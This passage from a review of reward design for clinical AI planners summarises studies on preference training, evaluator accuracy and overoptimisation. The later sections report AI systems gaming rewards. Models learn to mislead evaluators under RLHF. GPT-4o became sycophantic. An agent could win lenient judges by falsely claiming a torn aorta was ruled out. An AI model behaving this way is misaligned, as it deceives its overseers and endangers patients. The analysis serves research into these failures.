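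Adjusting for these features hardly changed the ranking of the ten models (the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.96). This is reassuring for someone choosing a model, but less so for training, because a planner learns from individual pairs and can add bold text much more easily than it can improve its diagnoses. Wu and colleagues had no ground truth for the clinicians' questions, and they warn that "incorrect but persuasive answers could be over-preferred".

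### The infertility-care study

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, compared clinicians' choices with a measure of accuracy. They used 8,201 treatment records from a hospital in Sichuan, China. From a patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound report and medical history, a model had to write out its reasoning and make five decisions:

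- the type of infertility
- the initial diagnosis
- the treatment, from 11 options such as standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or ICSI, in which a specialist injects a single sperm into the egg
- the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, from 12 options
- the starting dose of the stimulating hormone

The model wrote the whole plan at once, so the task was simpler than an agent's, though the decisions depend on one another.

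Liu and colleagues used SFT to train an 8-billion-parameter medical model on the records. A language model wrote out the reasoning for thousands of cases, guided by six sample cases that two expert physicians had prepared, because writing it by hand would have cost too much. The researchers then tried three ways to improve the SFT model. In-context prompting added guideline text to the prompt, with an instruction to use it only when unsure, and left the model's parameters unchanged. DPO and GRPO trained the model further on 1,678 cases, including many rare treatments and many cases that the SFT model had got wrong.

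Each DPO pair consisted of the plan from the patient's record and the SFT model's own plan for the same patient. The recorded plan was always treated as the preferred one, and no clinician compared the two. In 300 of the 1,678 cases, the SFT model's plan already matched the record on both treatment and regimen, so the model could learn only differences in diagnosis, dose or wording from those pairs.

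For GRPO, a fixed formula scored each plan by its agreement with the record:

$$r = 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}.$$

The first three components reward a match with the record. The dose component is 1 if the dose is within 25 units of the recorded one, 0.5 if it is within 50, and 0 otherwise. A plan with the recorded type and treatment, a different regimen, and a dose 40 units off would score $0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6$. Neither the initial diagnosis nor the quality of the reasoning affects the reward.

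| Agreement with the record | SFT | In-context prompting | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.57% | 90.83% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment | 73.81% | 74.76% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Drug regimen | 63.70% | 59.44% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 75.01% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one match | 87.45% | 87.21% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Initial diagnosis, all matched | 16.08% | 16.09% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
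| Average dose error (units) | 43.88 | 48.38 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

DPO reduced the partial match on initial diagnosis from 87.45% to 41.29%. Average accuracy barely changed because it excludes diagnosis. This is a reason to be cautious about the accuracy gains that Savage and colleagues found with DPO on another clinical task.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the plans being long and sharing most of their text, which dilutes the signal about the parts that differ. Another possible cause is that the rejected plan was always written by the SFT model. DPO could then lower its loss by making the model's usual phrasing less likely, including its phrasing of correct diagnoses. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

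A panel of reproductive medicine specialists then reviewed 100 cases, choosing the best of the SFT, GRPO and original physician's plans without knowing the source of each. They picked SFT 51.2% of the time, GRPO 26.2% and the original plan 22.7%. On five-point scales, they rated SFT slightly higher than GRPO for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08) and treatment feasibility (4.21 against 4.09). Their ratings for diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly. They found fewer irrelevant or invented statements in GRPO's reasoning (15.0% against 18.6% for SFT).

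### What accuracy meant in the infertility study

Liu and colleagues call this result an "alignment paradox" because training improved the model's accuracy but made it less attractive to clinicians. They attribute this to GRPO's reward, which covered only the answers, so the reasoning drifted away from the style that physicians expect. That explanation is plausible, but the case for a paradox is weak.

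Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded decisions, but the panel liked the recorded plans least. If the panel judged those plans correctly, matching them more often is a weak sign of quality. The panel's choices are a poor guide to accuracy if the records were right. The panel may also have disliked how the recorded plans were presented, since doctors wrote them for a medical record and not for comparison. Liu and colleagues add that several regimens can be valid for one patient, so a sound choice can count as an error.

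The accuracy gap is also tiny. The reported percentages imply a test set of 821 cases, each with three decisions. GRPO matched the recorded treatment in 22 more cases than SFT and the recorded regimen in 11 fewer, and the two did equally well on infertility type. That is a net gain of 11 decisions out of 2,463, equivalent to about one of the 300 decisions in the panel's 100 cases. A gap this small can't explain why the panel chose SFT twice as often. The clinicians must have been responding mostly to something else, and their ratings suggest it was the reasoning and the apparent feasibility of the plan.

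Clear reasoning has some value of its own because a doctor can check it. But the SFT model had learned to imitate reasoning that another language model wrote, and the panel's preference for its plans doesn't show that its decisions were better. The 2-to-1 majority is also a poor measure of how much better the panel thought the SFT plans were, because the ratings differed by only about a tenth of a point.

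The average also hides an uneven change across treatments. The rates for each treatment imply that GRPO matched 443 of 483 standard IVF cases, up from 418 with SFT, but only 52 of 96 standard ICSI cases, down from 61. Nearly all of its gain on treatment therefore came from the most common option. This is the same problem as with planners P and Q. An error on an ICSI case may harm the patient more than a correct IVF recommendation helps, because standard IVF can fail to fertilise any eggs if the sperm are too weak.

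The researchers did not compare pregnancies, births or complications under the different plans, so the study can't show whether the panel or the records came closer to the domain goal. It does show that clinicians' preferences and agreement with recorded decisions can rank the same plans differently. The panel never saw plans from DPO, the version trained on preference pairs, so the result gives no evidence of how clinicians would rate them.

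A hospital could test the panel's judgement with data it already has. Its records show which plans led to a pregnancy, so it could check whether the plans the panel rejected failed more often than those the panel chose. The comparison would have to adjust for age and hormone levels, because some patients had a better chance from the start.

### Radiotherapy plans in simulation and in real use

The panel's choices had no effect on any patient. In a 2021 study, McIntosh and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto examined whether doctors choose differently when a patient will receive the plan. They used radiotherapy plans, which set how the machine delivers radiation to a tumour and how much reaches healthy organs.

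UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021) is the hospital network's own account of the study. For each of 100 patients with prostate cancer, oncologists compared a plan from a machine-learning system with one made by a radiation therapist, without knowing which was which. Some patients had already finished treatment, so the choice did not affect their care, but the others were about to be treated with the plan the oncologist chose.

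Oncologists chose the machine's plan for 83% of patients in the exercise but only 61% in real use. The plans don't seem to have become worse. According to the abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, oncologists found 92% of the machine's plans acceptable in the exercise and 86% in real use, and the researchers treat this rate as stable.

UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022) reports a later talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the study's leaders. The machine's plan was better in about 80% of cases in both the exercise and real use. When it was better, oncologists chose it 92% of the time in the exercise and 71% in real use. In Bradley-Terry terms, the better plan's implied advantage falls from $\ln(0.92/0.08) \approx 2.4$ to $\ln(0.71/0.29) \approx 0.9$. A reward model trained on the real choices would still score the better plans higher, but by a much smaller margin.

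Higher stakes therefore did not make the doctors' choices more accurate by this standard. Berlin suggested that beliefs about the source played a part, because oncologists tended to think the plans they preferred came from people. That would fit Shekar and colleagues' study, in which physicians marked down answers they knew came from GPT-3. But the two phases involved different patients, and Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that the researchers could not fully explain the fall. The oncologists may also have had good reasons for their choices that the measures of plan quality did not capture.

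Their reluctance did not last. UHN reports that the hospital later used machine-generated plans for most of its prostate cancer patients. By Berlin's 2022 talk, oncologists had chosen between the two kinds of plan for more than 100 further patients and picked the machine's plan about 80% of the time. The doctors may have overcome an initial bias as they gained experience with the system, or they may simply have become used to it. The comparisons measured plan quality and doctors' choices, so we can't tell from them which plans led to more cures or fewer side effects.

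Even routine approval is an imperfect sign of a plan's quality. Jafar and Jia (2026), in *Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy*, write that the field has no definitive ground truth for judging plans and that doctors often unknowingly accept inferior ones. They cite an analysis of one clinical trial in which 9.1% of patients received plans with an avoidable 10% increase in the risk of complications in healthy tissue. In head and neck cancer, researchers have linked inferior plans to 20% lower two-year survival.

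Jafar and Jia nevertheless propose an AI planner that learns physicians' preferences from the plans they approved in the past, so that it can favour plans "most likely to receive physician approval". Such data alone would also teach the planner to repeat the inferior plans that physicians approved. Their design also draws on clinical guidelines, and they advise giving the guidelines priority so that deference to physicians does not limit plan quality.

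### Overrides as preference data

Doctors also reveal their preferences when they override a computer's advice. In *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues propose using these overrides as training data. If a system recommends treating the man with chest pain at once and the doctor orders a scan instead, the scan becomes the chosen action and immediate treatment the rejected one. Overrides are plentiful, and Singh and colleagues cite a review in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study.

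The label is more informative than an ordinary comparison because the doctor can propose an action the system never considered, and the hospital may later learn what happened to the patient. But an override doesn't always mean the advice was bad. Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of override, shown here with examples for chest pain.

| Type | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
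| Context | The patient mentions an allergy that is missing from his record | Its information about patients |
| Judgement | The doctor has the same facts and disagrees with the advice | The reward model |
| Workflow | The doctor agrees, but the scanner is in use | Nothing |
| Protocol | A hospital rule requires a specialist's approval | Its information about local rules |
| Capability | The doctor has never given the recommended drug and refers the patient elsewhere | Its estimate of the doctor's skill |

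Doctors rarely record which type applies, so a classifier has to infer it from clues such as the alternative they chose and their past overrides.

The capability type leads to what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In their example, the system recommends a heart failure drug, in line with guidelines. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts the advice. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If most of the staff do the same, a standard reward model learns to score referral higher, and training removes a correct recommendation because the staff found it difficult to follow.

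To prevent this, they make the preference model depend on the clinician's capability, $\kappa$, which runs from 0 to 1 and can differ between areas of medicine:

$$P(a' \succ a \mid s, c, \kappa) = \sigma\Big(\beta(\kappa)\big[R(s,a',c) - R(s,a,c)\big]\Big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa.$$

Here $a$ is the recommended action, $a'$ is the clinician's alternative, $s$ is the patient's condition and $R$ is the value of an action. The context $c$ includes how the organisation gets paid, because a clinic paid per visit has a reason to prefer referrals. The constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are positive, so more capable clinicians have more influence on the reward model.

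Whether this protects good advice depends on $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. In Singh and colleagues' example, 70% of clinicians have a capability of about 0.2 and override the correct recommendation, while the capable 30% accept it. Suppose the capable group has $\kappa = 1$ and each response counts in proportion to $\beta(\kappa)$. With $\beta_0 = \beta_1 = 1$, the overrides have a total weight of $0.7 \times 1.2 = 0.84$ and the acceptances $0.3 \times 2 = 0.60$, so the system still learns to favor the overrides. The acceptances outweigh the overrides only if $\beta_1$ is more than 2.5 times $\beta_0$.

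The formula also describes less capable clinicians poorly. Because $\beta(\kappa)$ is always positive, it implies that they choose the better action more often than not, though less often than experts. But clinicians who avoid an unfamiliar drug choose the worse action most of the time. Giving their labels less weight limits the damage but doesn't correct how the model explains their choices.

Estimating clinicians' capability is also difficult. The system bases its estimates on how well its current reward model predicts each clinician's choices, then uses those estimates to update the reward model. If the initial model reflects the majority's mistaken view, the few doctors who prescribe the drug correctly could look incompetent. Singh and colleagues propose basing the initial estimates on credentials and experience, and rejecting any reward model that gives higher rewards to actions associated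 with worse patient outcomes. They acknowledge that this check works only if the hospital can separate the effect of a decision from differences between patients.

They also describe failures that their method does not prevent. Skilled clinicians may share a bad habit, which the weighting then amplifies. Others may accept almost everything without thinking, which looks like agreement. Once the system stops recommending something, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so no new data can correct the mistake. For example, a system that has stopped suggesting scans for torn aortas could have a low override rate and still miss every case.

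Singh and colleagues developed the framework while working on a live clinical system, but they report no test of it on data. The override rates they give for different groups of clinicians are illustrative, and they write that validation is under way. The proposal usefully explains why overrides are hard to interpret, but there is no evidence yet that training on overrides improves care.

### Where expertise helps

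A doctor's expertise helps most when a plan contains a claim that the doctor can check. One MedArena user rejected an answer about a microscope image because the model had described a structure that was not there. A lay rater would probably have missed the error. Similarly, a cardiologist can see that a planner has misread an ECG or recommended a drug that the patient can't safely take.

This advantage depends partly on whether physicians see the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians in the skin-diagnosis study deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. Raters who compare two plans usually see both before committing to their own diagnosis. Developers could ask raters to write down a diagnosis and a next step before seeing the plans. They could also hide the source of each plan, since physicians' ratings may depend on who they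 think wrote it.

Neither measure helps when the facts available to the doctor are misleading, as when a man with a torn aorta has an ECG that fits a heart attack.

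## Reward model errors and reward hacking

Doctors can label only a small sample of plans, so training relies on a reward model or an LLM judge to score the rest. The last two of the five premises are that these scores stay accurate on plans no doctor has compared, and that raising the scores makes the plans better. On recent benchmarks for agents, the best evaluators are about 70% accurate on hard cases.

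### Accuracy on whole agent runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark built from 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair come from agents doing the same task with the same software tools, and the evaluator must pick the better one. The tasks involve complex planning, recovery from errors, questions that the available tools can't help with, and requests that the agent should refuse.

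About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary runs by several models. In the rest, a language model or a fixed rule introduced a fault, such as a dropped budget limit. LLM judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 against written criteria. The researchers then paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones, controlling for length so that an evaluator couldn't succeed just by picking the longer run. They kept a pair only if a further LLM comparison produced the same winner.

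Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for refusals, 0.81 for questions the tools couldn't help with, 0.75 for error recovery and 0.71 for complex planning. These figures don't measure how often the two people agreed with the LLM labels, which serve as the answer key.

The table shows four of the 21 evaluators, most of which date from 2025. Guessing would score 50%.

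| Evaluator | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (LLM judge) | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters (reward model) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 (LLM judge) | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (reward model) | 66.5% | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% |

Qwen-Plus had the best average, at 69.96%. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did no better than guessing on hard multi-turn planning. Its planning score could be off by about 11 points because there were only 73 such pairs. A developer who picked an evaluator by its average could get one that is weak on the kind of task the planner will face.

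An evaluator that is right 70% of the time can still be useful. On a separate tool-use benchmark, Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task four times and let each evaluator pick one attempt. Random picks scored 49.3, and perfect picks would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus's picks scored 55.1, about half of the possible gain. But reinforcement learning searches much more widely than a choice among four attempts, so it is more likely to find plans that the evaluator overrates.

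Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. That drop must be based on few examples, because no single trajectory in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens and only the longest pairs, read together, can exceed 32,000. The drop was milder when length was measured in turns. LLM judges averaged 60% on runs of up to five turns, 72% on runs of 16 to 20 and 66% on runs of more than 30, while reward models fell to 52% on the longest runs. Many real agent runs are longer than any in the benchmark.

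### Errors that a planner could learn to exploit

Random errors would mostly slow training down. Wang and colleagues found several errors that follow a pattern, which a planner can learn.

Weak judges often overlooked changed constraints. When a user revised a request midway, these judges tended to favour the run that completed the original plan. For example, a planner might arrange a CT scan with contrast dye before the doctor adds that the patient once had a severe reaction to the dye. A judge with this fault would score a run that goes ahead with the scan above one that stops and looks for an alternative.

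Judges also marked down direct answers and rewarded agents for calling tools they didn't need. A needless call can look minor. In one of the benchmark's pairs, a user asks for the total of 5, 10 and 15, and both agents get 30 from an adding tool. When the user later asks a follow-up question, the rejected agent uses the tool to add the same three numbers again. In a hospital, the needless call could be a blood test whose result is already in the record. The models that judged Planorama's trivia plans similarly preferred extra steps.

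The third pattern concerns retries, which judges tended to reward even when the agent repeated the failed call unchanged. In one rejected run, an agent asks a drawing tool for a finished image, gets back a heading with no image data, and sends the same request again. In the preferred run, the agent reads an error message, sees that its colour setting lacks a value, adds the value and succeeds. Retries would be harder to judge in medicine, where some repeats are correct. A second ECG can reveal a heart attack that the first one missed, but a laboratory that rejected an order for a missing form will reject it again if it is resubmitted unchanged.

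### False successes in computer use

Plan-RewardBench relies on LLM labels, whereas *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels throughout. Its 1,019 trajectories come from agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers in runs of up to 100 steps. Three annotators independently decided whether the agent had completed its task in each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Labelling and checking took about 800 hours.

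The researchers then gave 27 language models the text of each agent's reasoning and actions, along with the last five screenshots, and asked whether the run had succeeded. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, far above the best score on Plan-RewardBench. This is probably because many of the runs are easy to judge, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for pairs that are easy to confuse. On a subset of 284 hard runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on, the same judge scored 69.7% and the average judge 52%. About 70% of those runs had failed, so an evaluator that always answered "failure" would have done about as well as the best judge.

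Accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes by three to one. On the hard subset, the reported rates imply that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 60 successful runs and about 60 failed ones. If an agent were trained on those verdicts, about half of its rewarded runs would be failures.

Sun and colleagues trace the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Changing which screenshots the judges saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. A clinical planner could benefit from the same weakness by reporting that a torn aorta had been ruled out when the record contains no scan.

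### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the real goal, or that harms it. A wrong score alone is not reward hacking. The planner doesn't need to intend to exploit the score, because training strengthens whatever behaviour the score favours.

An honest error and overfitting can look similar from the outside. Suppose three planners all miss torn aortas:

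- One makes an honest error. It misreads ambiguous symptoms, and the mistake earns it no extra reward.
- One has overfitted. It has memorised details of its training cases, so on new patients both its reward and its accuracy fall.
- One has hacked its reward. It skips the scan and writes a summary that sounds thorough. On new patients its reward stays high, while the tears still go undetected.

Developers can distinguish reward hacking from overfitting by testing the planner on new cases, provided they can measure accuracy independently of the reward. The two problems can also occur together, because a reward model that has overfitted its preference pairs has more errors for a planner to exploit. Planners can also hack written rubrics and fixed checks against a known answer.

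In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so anyone who looked only at the proxy would have seen steady progress. Because the researchers chose a proxy with an obvious weakness, the result doesn't show how often reward hacking happens with better rewards.

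### Why selection favours errors

A score can mislead even if its errors average out to zero. Suppose a planner proposes four plans for the man with chest pain:

| Plan | True value | Error in the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 5 | +2 | 7 |
| D | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The average error is zero, but plan C, which has the highest score, has an error of +2. Training would favour C even though it is worth less than A. With more plans to choose from, the error in the highest score tends to be larger.

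Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of this effect. Let $X$ be the true value and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. The expected value of a plan with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

A plan that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average if values and errors have equal variance, and 0.75 if the error variance is three times the value variance.

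In this simple case, selecting harder for the score is wasteful but never harmful, because the expected value still rises with the score. Expected value usually falls only when the score is systematically wrong about unusual plans. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model may learn that longer answers are always better because they were better among the answers raters saw. Similarly, a clinical reward model trained on plans with two to six tests might learn that more tests mean better care, and a planner could then choose plans with twenty.

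### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues also measured how far a developer can optimise a reward before the results get worse, a problem known as overoptimisation. Human raters would have had to provide a huge number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

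With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors outweigh it (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty). Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers would raise the proxy score but give a worse answer.

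Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. AMIE's reward model was trained on only about twice that many, though newer models may need fewer labels than the GPT-3 models in this experiment.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still be overoptimized. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that output quality also rises and then falls as training moves the policy further from the reference model.

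More recent work explains the first part of the curve and adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a choice among answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain cannot exceed

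$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given case. While $K$ is small, the bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, which matches the initial rise that Gao and colleagues observed. Once $K$ passes the second term, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the bound and risks overoptimisation.

With 5,000 comparisons, the second term is 9.2 if every answer is relevant to the case and 4.6 if only 1% are. This suggests a KL setting suited to common presentations could be too loose for rare ones, which few comparisons resemble.

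Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Either way, extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant, 500 times as many comparisons raise the theoretical ceiling by only about 37%.

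Neither set of experiments models the gap between raters' labels and people's real intent, an error that matters a great deal in medicine. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. The gold score stands for what raters prefer, so the curves measure how well a proxy reproduces the raters' judgement. A developer could stop training at the peak and still have a planner that repeats every mistake its raters share.

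### Limits of the KL penalty and of ensembles

The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without it. The penalty worked like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

The penalty also does little to protect rare cases. In the earlier example of torn aortas with a misleading ECG, the doctors' errors lowered the score of the plan with the scan by about 0.41 relative to the plan without it. Suppose the planner starts by ordering the scan for 90% of patients who present this way, and the penalty's weight is 0.1. The policy that maximises the penalised objective orders the scan for only about 13% of them, because the odds of ordering it fall from 9 to $9e^{-0.41/0.1} \approx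 0.15$. If one patient in a hundred presents this way, the change adds about 0.016 to the average KL divergence, which a developer monitoring that average would hardly notice.

An ensemble combines several reward models so that their errors partly cancel. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which this reduced overoptimisation, though one of them found that it did not eliminate reward hacking. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models. If three models each have an error variance of 1, and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, their average still has an error variance of 0.8, and adding more such models can't bring it below 0.7.

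The judges in OSReward shared many of their errors. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost. At least one judge was right on 99% of the runs, but a high figure is expected when there are only two possible verdicts and the judges range from very lenient to strict.

Training a judge specifically to catch false successes looks more promising. Sun and colleagues trained an open model with 35 billion parameters to do this, and it recognised 60% of the failures in the hard subset. Another open model of similar size, without this training, recognised 1.5%. An agent could still exploit the 40% that the trained model missed.

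### Approval without correctness

The overoptimisation experiments used a model in place of human raters, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had a language model write short programs and answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

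For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model using a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar answers, and another using a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
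|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the extra approval came mostly from wrong outputs that looked right. In one programming problem, evaluators easily found the error in the original model's clearly organised program, which passed 58% of the full test suite. The program written after RLHF passed only 27%, but it was hard to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote.

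As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself. Correctness then improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward model never received the story that the questions were about, so it could not check whether answers were correct. The model being trained received only the story's opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

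Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using the full text and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the length limit had cut off only about a third of the problems, so the result for that task may be more reliable. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long texts either.

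The original reading results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence about rewards that cannot detect correctness. Some clinical rewards could have this problem. A reward model given a planner's recommendation without the ECG and test results can score the recommendation only on how convincing it sounds.

### User feedback and GPT-4o

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

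OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. Still, a thumbs-up has the same weakness as the immediate ratings in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, because users usually give it before they know whether the advice was good.

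## Rewarding correct clinical decisions and the steps that lead to them

In some medical tasks, developers already know the right answer, so they can reward the model for reaching it and leave raters' opinions out of training.

### Exam questions

Exams are the easiest source of known answers. *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. With rewards only for correct answers in a basic format, accuracy rose from 42% to 50% on new questions from the same exam, and from 47% to 50% on Indian entrance exams.

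The reasoning became less reliable in one respect. LLM judges counted the unsupported or invented claims in each answer, and the average rose from 0.69 to 1.21 on the US questions and from 0.40 to 0.85 on the Indian ones. Longer answers probably don't explain the whole increase, because the number of accurate medical claims rose by only 7% and 1%, respectively.

Gu and colleagues then kept the reward for a correct answer and added smaller rewards for separating the analysis from the conclusion, referring back to the analysis, and staying on topic. Accuracy rose further, to 52% and 55%, and invented claims fell to 1.06 and 0.64, still more than before training. The added rewards depend on the structure of an answer, so an answer can earn them in full even if it contains a false claim in the right place.

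Exam questions also supply the relevant facts at the start, so a model trained on them can learn which treatment fits a torn aorta but not what to ask a man with chest pain.

### Simulated patients with a known best procedure

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built three simulated tasks in which the agent has to ask for the facts. It reviews requests to refill a prescription, works up patients with chest or abdominal pain, or chooses how strongly to treat a patient with a blood thinner. At each turn it either asks about one finding or commits to a final action. The reward is

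$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n,$$

where $\mu$ is the patient's hidden condition, $a$ is the final action, $U$ is the value that the researchers assigned to that action for that condition, and $n$ is the number of questions.

In one refill case, the best procedure is to ask about declining kidney function, how severe the decline is, and dehydration, then adjust the dose. The action is worth 0.90 and the three questions subtract 0.09, so the reward is 0.81. A fourth question would be worthwhile only if it were likely to improve the decision's value by more than 0.03.

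Because Murphy and Saenz set every probability in the simulator, they could calculate the best procedure exactly. For one patient with chest pain, that procedure is to ask about a heart-damage marker in the blood, the ECG, breathlessness and low blood pressure, then start emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. But the simulation is crude because the hidden condition is only a level of severity, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the patient has a torn aorta or a heart attack.

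They trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model with GRPO, using 300 cases per task and eight runs per case. Training with only the reward above, which they call outcome-only training, raised the average reward on 60 new pain cases from 0.251 to 0.285. The average number of questions per case fell from 2.5 to 1.8, while the best procedure uses almost four. Asking fewer questions saved about 0.02 of reward per case, more than half of the improvement.

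The average reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. Only two of the 60 patients were high-risk, so this lowered the overall average by 0.002. For one of the two, the trained model asked a single question and admitted the patient in half of its runs, for a reward of 0.17. The best procedure was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. Having a known answer therefore doesn't prevent the problem with planners P and Q, in which small gains in common cases outweigh failures in rare ones.

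### Credit for informative questions

To discourage rushed decisions, Murphy and Saenz added a process reward for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. They measured uncertainty as entropy, $H$, which is zero when the condition is certain and highest when every possibility is equally likely. The credit for question $t$ is

$$\Phi_t = H\big(p(\mu \mid F_{t-1})\big) - H\big(p(\mu \mid F_t)\big),$$

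where $F_t$ is the set of findings known after that question. The training reward becomes $R + \lambda\sum_t \Phi_t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much information is worth.

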